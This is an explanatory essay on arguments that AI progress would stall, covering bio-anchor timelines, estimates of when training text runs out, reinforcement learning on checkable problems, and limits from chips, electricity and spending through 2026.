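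The critics are right that nobody should have treated 2050 as an established finding. Kokotajlo, who thought Cotra's framework the best available, recalls replacing the values in her spreadsheet with his own and getting a median date of about 2030. But the worm estimates affect the date less than they affect a reader's confidence in it. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a requirement that is a thousand times too high delays the date by only about three years. An error in the growth rate compounds every year. The deeper objection is that developers may lack something other than computing power, and it applies whatever the numbers are.

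### Forecasters since 2020

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 percent, with a median date of about 2050. By 2022 her median was 2040. If Platt's law had held, it would have shifted to 2052.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, about some of the same quantities. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $35 million by the end of 2024 and then double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these answers into Cotra's model, the middle date moved about 2090, later than before. When asked directly, the superforecasters were more doubtful still. They gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows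 by more than 15 percent, a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070.

By July 2023 the forecasts of 2024 spending and of how much computing a dollar would buy were already too low. Some of the superforecasters had used outdated prices and so predicted future prices higher than what chips already cost. Many had taken current spending and added a modest increase. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 while the tournament was still running. Cotra also got some of these numbers wrong, but her forecast of the price of computing was closer, even though she made it earlier.

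Earlier forecasters had predicted dates that were too early. Moravec's date of 2010 passed without human-level AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1999, as a teenager, that the most realistic date for self-improving AI to surpass people was 2020. By February 2026, however, Cotra's date looked too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her model had given less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as forecasters' median by then.

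The horizon, Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, had also become easier to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. Alexander wrote in the same essay that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours, and had nearly reached a day. He concluded that a horizon of seconds was too short, but he doubted that AI would need a horizon of years, because people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. If that guess also holds for the horizon in Cotra's formula, a horizon of one month requires about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020, about 100 times the requirement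 in the fourth row of her table. At 10.7-fold growth a year, this adds about two years to the wait.

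## The claim that training text would run out, 2022–2026

Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a developer with ten times as much computing power should train on about three times as much text. Factories can make more chips, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Researchers soon began estimating how long that supply would last, and sceptics had a new reason to expect progress in language models to stall.

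### Estimating the supply

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, made the first careful estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes, which left mainly books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They added up the digitised books, papers and public computer code, assumed that these make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training collection, and estimated the total at about 9 trillion words.

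The largest collection in October 2022 had 2 trillion words. Training collections were doubling about every 16 months, while the supply of good text grew by only 4 or 5 percent a year. At that rate, developers would need 9 trillion words in about three years, after a little over two doublings. The full model gave an earlier median date, in 2024. Lower-quality text, such as most of what people post online, would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

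None of this was meant to show that AI would stall. In their summary of the work, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called it unrealistic to assume that nobody would find better ways to use data. They estimated about a 20 percent chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the date in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated the usable supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, up from about 10 trillion in the old estimate. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely 2028. Other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, which made the supply about five times larger. They had also found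 that a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

The date also depends on demand. Because training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter needs this many tokens:

D = √(20 × training compute / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run known in September 2026, would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which is roughly the whole supply of text. Companies that train small models on extra text would reach that limit sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times.

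Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate users' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### A hundred thousand times too little

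*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) made the shortage part of an argument about human-level AI, written as a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic starts from an estimate that a model needs 10³⁵ FLOP of training before it can write text the length of a scientific paper that nobody can tell from a person's work. Training on that scale would take 100,000 times more data than anyone seemed to have. The sceptic warns that people mistake "five orders of magnitude" for a factor of five, which a few clever tricks could cover.

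The 100,000 comes from the formula above. A run of 10³⁵ FLOP calls for about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 6 trillion, close to the 2022 estimate of good text. With 300 trillion tokens available, the shortfall is about 2,000-fold, which is still too large to close because the supply of text grows by only a few percent a year. The sceptic would be right if developers could improve models only by training them to predict more human text.

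The 10³⁵ FLOP requirement therefore applied to only one method. Patel's sceptic knew that models might also learn from their own attempts at problems, but objected that nobody had shown that such practice gives a model new abilities rather than bringing out ones it already has. The believer replied that practice becomes feasible once a model gets the right answer at least occasionally, because developers can then reward its successes, even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Patel himself gave 70 percent odds that scaling, together with better methods and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040.

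Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the problem at a conference in Vancouver in December 2024. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet" (The Star, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). He compared data to a fossil fuel that had now run out (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). He expected progress to continue as developers turned to model-written data and to systems that reason, one of which OpenAI had already released.

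### Practice on problems with checkable answers

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI explained little about how it trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025, in its paper on DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek started with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt received a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0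 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method could not work until models were already fairly good, as Patel's believer had expected.

In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a model without giving it any worked solutions, and its score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, because attempts in which it checked its work or tried another approach succeeded more often. The training needed almost no new human text, since the model could attempt the same problem many times and learn from each attempt.

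DeepSeek has since made this standard practice. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate all of them.

The clearest measure of progress since then is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has an answer that a program can check, and the hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI had paid for many of the problems and could see them, but Epoch AI withheld some, and a model with that score can't have failed many of those. The problems were unpublished, so the models could not have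 found the solutions in their training text.

Some evidence supported Patel's sceptic on the question of new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The versions without reinforcement learning eventually solved at least as many problems, so the training had mostly made the models find solutions more reliably. But a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. After OpenAI's AI found its new multiplication method in October 2026, it was hard to argue that models could only repeat what they had read.

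### Whether practice gets too expensive

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning (RL) needs far too much computing power to replace pre-training as a source of steady progress. From charts that OpenAI had published with o1, he inferred that a model could make the same gain on the AIME either by reasoning for 100 times as long on each question or by training with about 10,000 times as much RL computing power. He estimated that a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL computing power.

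He thought reinforcement learning had looked cheap because developers started with so little of it that they could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total bill. That period was ending. xAI had indicated that it used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. When the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

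Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it rests on one company's charts of one early method, with results mostly from one exam. Kaplan and colleagues' pre-training curve was also accurate for the training method of its day, but Hoffmann and colleagues then found a better one. When Ord wrote, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 13 percent. Most of the rise to 97.6 percent came in the next eleven months, though nobody increased reinforcement learning a millionfold in that time. The leading companies don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much of the gain came from more computing, better practice problems or better methods, so Ord may still be right that scaling up the same methods brings little improvement.

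His figures also show why companies made models reason for longer when answering questions. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of AIME problems with one attempt each and 83 percent when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. This needs no extra training text, but each question costs more to answer. It also helps more with reasoning than with facts. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* comes close to the larger one on reasoning tests when it is allowed to reason for longer, but it still trails on tests of knowledge.

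### Text written by models

Developers also use models to write training text. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, for training smaller models. After this training, one with 32 billion parameters scored about 73 percent on the AIME.

Developers usually make synthetic pre-training text by having a model rewrite good web pages in other forms, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens this way. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were computer code. The finished dataset held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them.

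One worry about training on model-written text is that errors and omissions will build up. *RePro* (2025) cites experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which each model learned from the previous model's output, and the models quickly degenerated. Rare knowledge disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in a million and a model writes 100,000 sentences, there is about a 90 percent chance that the fact is missing, in which case the next model can't learn it. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so the web may be moving in this direction.

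Rewriting avoids most of this, because the facts always come from a human source and developers keep human text in the mixture. But it can't supply facts that the source lacks. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) notes that repeating the same text brings little gain after about four passes, so its researchers train a model to get more from the same pages by writing new text based on them. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), researchers still don't know exactly when and why model-written text works. It is easier to use in mathematics and code, because a program can remove wrong answers before training.

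### How much text the newest models use

The leading American companies no longer say how much text they train on, but several other developers do. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the figures for Meta's Llama models, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a recent model that is especially strong in Korean.

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of the 300 trillion estimate |
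|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 | 5% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 6% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 11% |

The counts are only roughly comparable, since developers divide text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion by other developers' methods. Some of the tokens are also repeated or model-written, so these models have used a smaller share of human text than the last column indicates.

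Villalobos and colleagues had measured growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the largest collections. At that rate, collections would have grown from Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens to about 90 trillion by 2026. The largest documented collection is about a third of that, so growth has slowed to roughly 45 percent a year, at least among companies that publish figures. If the slower rate continues, developers will reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032, instead of around the end of 2028 at the old rate.

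The slowdown came well before text ran out, and OpenAI seems to have changed course because reinforcement learning gave it more for its money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model released in February 2025, disappointing. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training. Another hundredfold increase in compute, like those between earlier generations, would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. By the formula, that requires about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the estimated supply.

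Training text is already short in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national collections of data by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of usable text, it has about 4 trillion tokens, a fraction of what one large model uses. Chinese developers make up the difference with text in English and other languages, and their models still write good Chinese.

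### Learning from less

Training text hasn't run out, but how much of it models need still troubles people who doubt that present methods lead to human-level AI. According to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a college-age person has encountered about 350 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 75,000 times as many.

Models don't need all of that text to learn a language. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. One test asks which of two sentences is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The first year's winner chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, as often as Llama 2, which had trained on more than 10,000 times as much text. Miller and Chomsky's table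 of word sequences could not have learned so much from so few words. But the winner did less well on tests of understanding, and no model trained on only 100 million words has been able to write a program or explain a contract.

Patel's believer answered the comparison with people by arguing that a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so part of the learning happened before birth.

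Sutskever made a stronger complaint in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people", a problem he considered more basic than the amount of data. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he thought models resemble the first, only more so. He guessed a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

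Another sceptic, writing a month earlier, put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at well under 0.1 percent, under a strict definition that included learning from as few examples as people do and coping with situations unlike any in training. The sceptic argued that tests for language models mostly reward memory and that developers have no collection of recorded computer work comparable to the web's text. Researchers would also need a new approach, which the sceptic thought could hardly go from first idea to finished system in seven years. Critics replied that the language models of 2025 would have sounded just as absurd in 2018, when only a paper or two had described the approach behind them.

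The sceptic's evidence included ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. People could solve nearly all of them, but the best AI systems scored under 30 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, which the same foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring data efficiency. Its small games come without instructions, so players must learn the controls and the goal by acting. Their score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Having read a great deal is not enough to pass. When the test appeared, people could finish every game, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

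Nobody can now reasonably claim that models trained on huge amounts of text cannot learn something new from a little experience. Sutskever could answer that developers have had eight months to train models on similar games, which would make the models more like his first student. The gap between the two OpenAI scores also shows how much a score depends on the software around the model. A person finishes one of these games in minutes, but learning a job takes months, during which mistakes may go unnoticed for weeks and no program marks the answers.

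## The claim that chips, power and money set the limit, 2025–2026

Models that learn from practice problems need little new text but a great deal of computing power, so by late 2025 the most serious sceptical argument was again about hardware. Tim Dettmers made the fullest version of it. His 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power had put human-level machines decades away. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) he based his case instead on chips, which he said had almost stopped improving.

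Dettmers knew the subject well, having developed QLoRA, a widely used method for adapting a large model on a few chips by storing its parameters with fewer bits. He also considered AI useful, and a month later he advised people to let AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, write more than 90 percent of their code and text. He disclosed that a model had written over 95 percent of the essay from his dictated remarks.

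Dettmers takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to include physical work, a stricter standard than doing nearly all the mental work people do. Part of his case is therefore about robots. He thinks their training data will stay too expensive and that most of the jobs they can't yet do, such as folding laundry, are hardly worth automating. The rest of his argument applies to any AI that needs more computing power.

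### From caches to the end of scaling

Dettmers starts with the fact that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can add or multiply them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic, but by his account the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Processors keep data close to their arithmetic circuits in small memories called caches. Designers build all three levels of cache from the same technology, yet the bigger ones are slower because the data has further to go. He writes that engineers could easily design a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

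Dettmers also calls the transformer "close to physically optimal". A program that processes information has to bring together facts that lie far apart and then work on them in one place, and the transformer does both in nearly the simplest way. He expects very little gain from alternatives such as state-space models, which tackle the same problem by carrying along a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.

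He also holds that GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, designers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and fast memory stacked beside the processor. They have also moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and there is little room to go lower. Engineers can still improve how they connect chips in racks, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

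Finally, Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponential resources: each improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the last. One reason is that ideas in a mature field overlap, so a new one mostly refines an old one. He points to particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out. For years, better chips offset most of the rising cost of AI. Because they no longer do, he wrote, there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". By that estimate, scaling (improving models by using more computing power) would end by December 2027.

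### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, Fu accepted that there are real constraints but thought the industry was far from reaching them. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips can do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Models also lag behind the hardware. Developers had trained the models people were judging in 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 newest-generation chips had not yet produced any models.

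Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, calculated the same 20 percent for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that Meta was training in 2025. Meta reported that each of its 32,000 chips performed 390 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Nvidia rates that chip, the H100, at nearly 2,000 trillion. With Llama 3, Meta had used 16-bit numbers on the same kind of chip and reached 40 percent, which was also about 400 trillion operations a second. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubled the chip's rated speed but did not increase the speed Meta achieved. This suggests that something other than arithmetic, probably moving data, limited the speed, as Dettmers says.

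Putting all the unused capacity to work would bring only a one-time fivefold gain, about as much as training compute has been gaining every year.

Fu's point about the lag has held up better. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the generation Fu had been waiting for, and that 400,000 chips would come online next. By their specifications, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips are about 16 times as fast as the 16,000 chips Meta used for Llama 3. Huang also announced in the post that AGI had arrived, but The Next Web (2026) noted that his company had sold OpenAI the chips.

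### What a dollar of chips buys

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is the easiest to check. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers had paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year (uncertainty range 36 to 66 percent). The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones doesn't raise a chip's score. Shorter numbers, the main example of a gain that works only once, therefore can't explain the rise.

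On the same measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the 2020 A100, and all of that gain came after the supposed peak. Progress came in spurts, as one might expect if it depended on occasional new features. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

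Dettmers could fairly object that these speeds come from specification sheets and ignore memory. The GB300 does arithmetic about 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but reads its memory only about 11 times as fast. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, name the fast memory used in such chips as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware.

Chip makers have responded by fitting more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total speed at which AI chips can read their memory has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used a measure that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. Capacity to run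 agents per unit of arithmetic therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold. If moving data is what matters, as Dettmers argues, measuring arithmetic alone understates how fast chips are improving.

His forecast about racks can still come true, since part of this gain came from joining 72 chips in one rack. NVIDIA says its next-generation Rubin racks produce up to 30 times the output per megawatt of GB300 racks on one test with coding agents. That is NVIDIA's own figure for a favourable case, but even three times the output would be a large improvement.

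### The transformer and the cost of progress

Nobody has proved that the transformer is close to optimal. Even if no other design could move data around a chip more efficiently, a model might still be able to learn more from each operation. DeepSeek kept the transformer when it added reinforcement learning, and its model became far better at mathematics.

Dettmers supports the idea of a physical ceiling with an argument about brains. He writes that a primate's food supply predicts its number of neurons very closely, and that people could not have evolved bigger brains because a pregnant woman's gut couldn't feed both her own brain and the child's. That may explain the size of the human brain, but engineers can give a machine as much power as tens of millions of brains use.

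Dettmers is right that linear progress needs exponential resources, as the scaling laws of 2020 had already shown. But this rule applies to improving on the best existing model. The price of matching a level of performance that has already been reached falls very quickly, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that it is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

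Dettmers's essay contains evidence that large amounts of computing are not strictly necessary. He wrote that two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had matched the leaders with modest resources, and that he preferred Moonshot's model to one of Anthropic's for coding. He meant this as a warning that expensive data centres could quickly lose their value. But if small teams can match the leaders through better methods, the leaders' computing was never the minimum required. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Following probably takes fewer resources than leading, so Moonshot's results don't show that it could have reached that level first.

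### Supply and results in 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing, though more slowly than in the rush after ChatGPT. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales.

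| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Computing power of the largest single site | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Electric power of the largest single site | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
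| Chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold |

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has recently grown around fourfold a year. If the two together used a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the total grew 2.5-fold a year, at that rate they would need all of it after about three years. From then on, their computing power could grow only as fast as the total.

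Dettmers had called the improvements of 2025 unimpressive and wrote that those of 2026 and 2027 would have to be better, and in 2026 they were better. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record, 169, about two months earlier. Fable's score was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later.

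Bogaart and colleagues warn that one score is "just one data point", and the score doesn't separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods. The index also measures performance on tests rather than in jobs. In the same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Dettmers gave scaling until the end of 2027, which is still a year away.

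### Electric power

Epoch AI studied in 2024 whether training runs could keep growing until 2030, and concluded that electricity would probably be the tightest limit, ahead of chips and data. Its central estimate was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it would reach that level in early 2029, or in early 2032 if it grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year.

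In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The 2024 study estimated that a single site might reach one to five gigawatts by 2030. At the present pace, the record would pass five gigawatts in the autumn of 2028, so either that estimate was too low or growth at single sites will slow at about that time. Developers could avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

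More efficient chips do more computing with the same amount of electricity. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than its electric power, because each watt does about 40 percent more computing every year. Most of the growth, though, has come from building larger sites. An earlier Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found the same pattern between 2019 and 2025, when the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year.

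### Money

Dettmers's argument is strongest on spending. If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips has to grow by about two-thirds a year. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different years, but no industry can grow that fast for long. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. If it grew by two-thirds a year, it would pass 7 percent in about 2029. Railway building in Britain reached roughly that share of the economy in 1847, just before investment collapsed.

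The largest buyers are already spending almost as much as they earn. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Anthropic shows how much now depends on continued growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. Fortune reported in November that a securities filing listed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That would cover 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, or about two and a half years if spending keeps growing fourfold annually. According to the same filing, revenue for the quarter was $17 billion,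 up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, which was much slower than before but still equivalent to nearly fivefold growth over a year.

In August, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop computing growth. Investors became less confident in the autumn. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, and chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

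Lower share prices don't cancel existing orders, but they make it more expensive to raise money for new ones. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales run only to the middle of 2026, too early to show any effect. In June, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In another analysis, it expects a shortage to make the best models more expensive to use, while cheaper models catch up with today's best.

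### What a slowdown would do

If the growth of computing has to slow around 2028 to 2030, as the figures for power and spending suggest, the effect on AI's progress depends on how much of that progress comes from computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a long delay. They start from METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates. They assume that better methods also come from spending on computing, because researchers need it for experiments. Under that assumption, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing.

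In METR's data the time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from tasks of an hour to tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, takes seven or eight doublings, or a little over four years. If computing power took twice as long to double, the same progress would take nearly nine years. Whitfill and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's own projection of its computing power that AI would handle month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. They acknowledge that their experimental evidence for the theory is limited, and their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own improvement without more computing power.

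*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify agreements to restrain AI, makes the opposite assumption. It describes progress from an AI that can take over a laboratory's programming (F = 0) to one that surpasses human scientists in every field (F = 1) with a formula equivalent to

pace of progress = θ × 10^F × √(research computing)

where θ is a constant. Quadrupling the computing only doubles the pace, but AI at the end of the scale makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start. The paper assumes that computing doubles every six months, and AI then needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three to cover the second. Solving the formula for slower growth, with the same share of computing going to research, gives these times.

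| Computing doubles every | Months from F = 0 to F = 1 |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 |
| 9 months | 21 |
| 12 months | 22 |
| Never | 31 |

In this model, stopping the growth of computing causes a delay of about a year, because the AI does more and more of the work. The model assumes the factor of ten, which nobody has measured. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, but that measures usage, not how much faster the research goes.

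Both models describe delays. A limit on growth prevents human-level AI only if the computing it needs exceeds the level at which growth stops. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and then stop growing, as Dettmers expects, the largest would use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Counting threefold yearly gains from better methods since 2020, that equals about 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. The estimate of the computing needed for human-level AI to which Cotra gave the most weight was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 300 times more. If both kinds of growth had continued, developers would have closed that gap in about two years. With a fixed computing budget and methods that improve by 50 percent a year, they would need about 14 years, which puts human-level AI in the early 2040s.

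10³² would become a ceiling only if methods stopped improving as well. Cotra's estimate based on the size of the genome, and everything larger, would then be out of reach, but her two smallest estimates, 10²⁸ and 10³¹, would be below the ceiling. To conclude "will not happen" from the end of scaling, Dettmers needs to show that human-level AI requires more than the ceiling allows, and he gives no figure for what it requires.

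Existing chips would also keep working even if the number of chips stopped growing. Li and Bye calculate that hardware built with the fast memory expected from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once, using the best models of 2026. Some of those agents could work on finding better methods.
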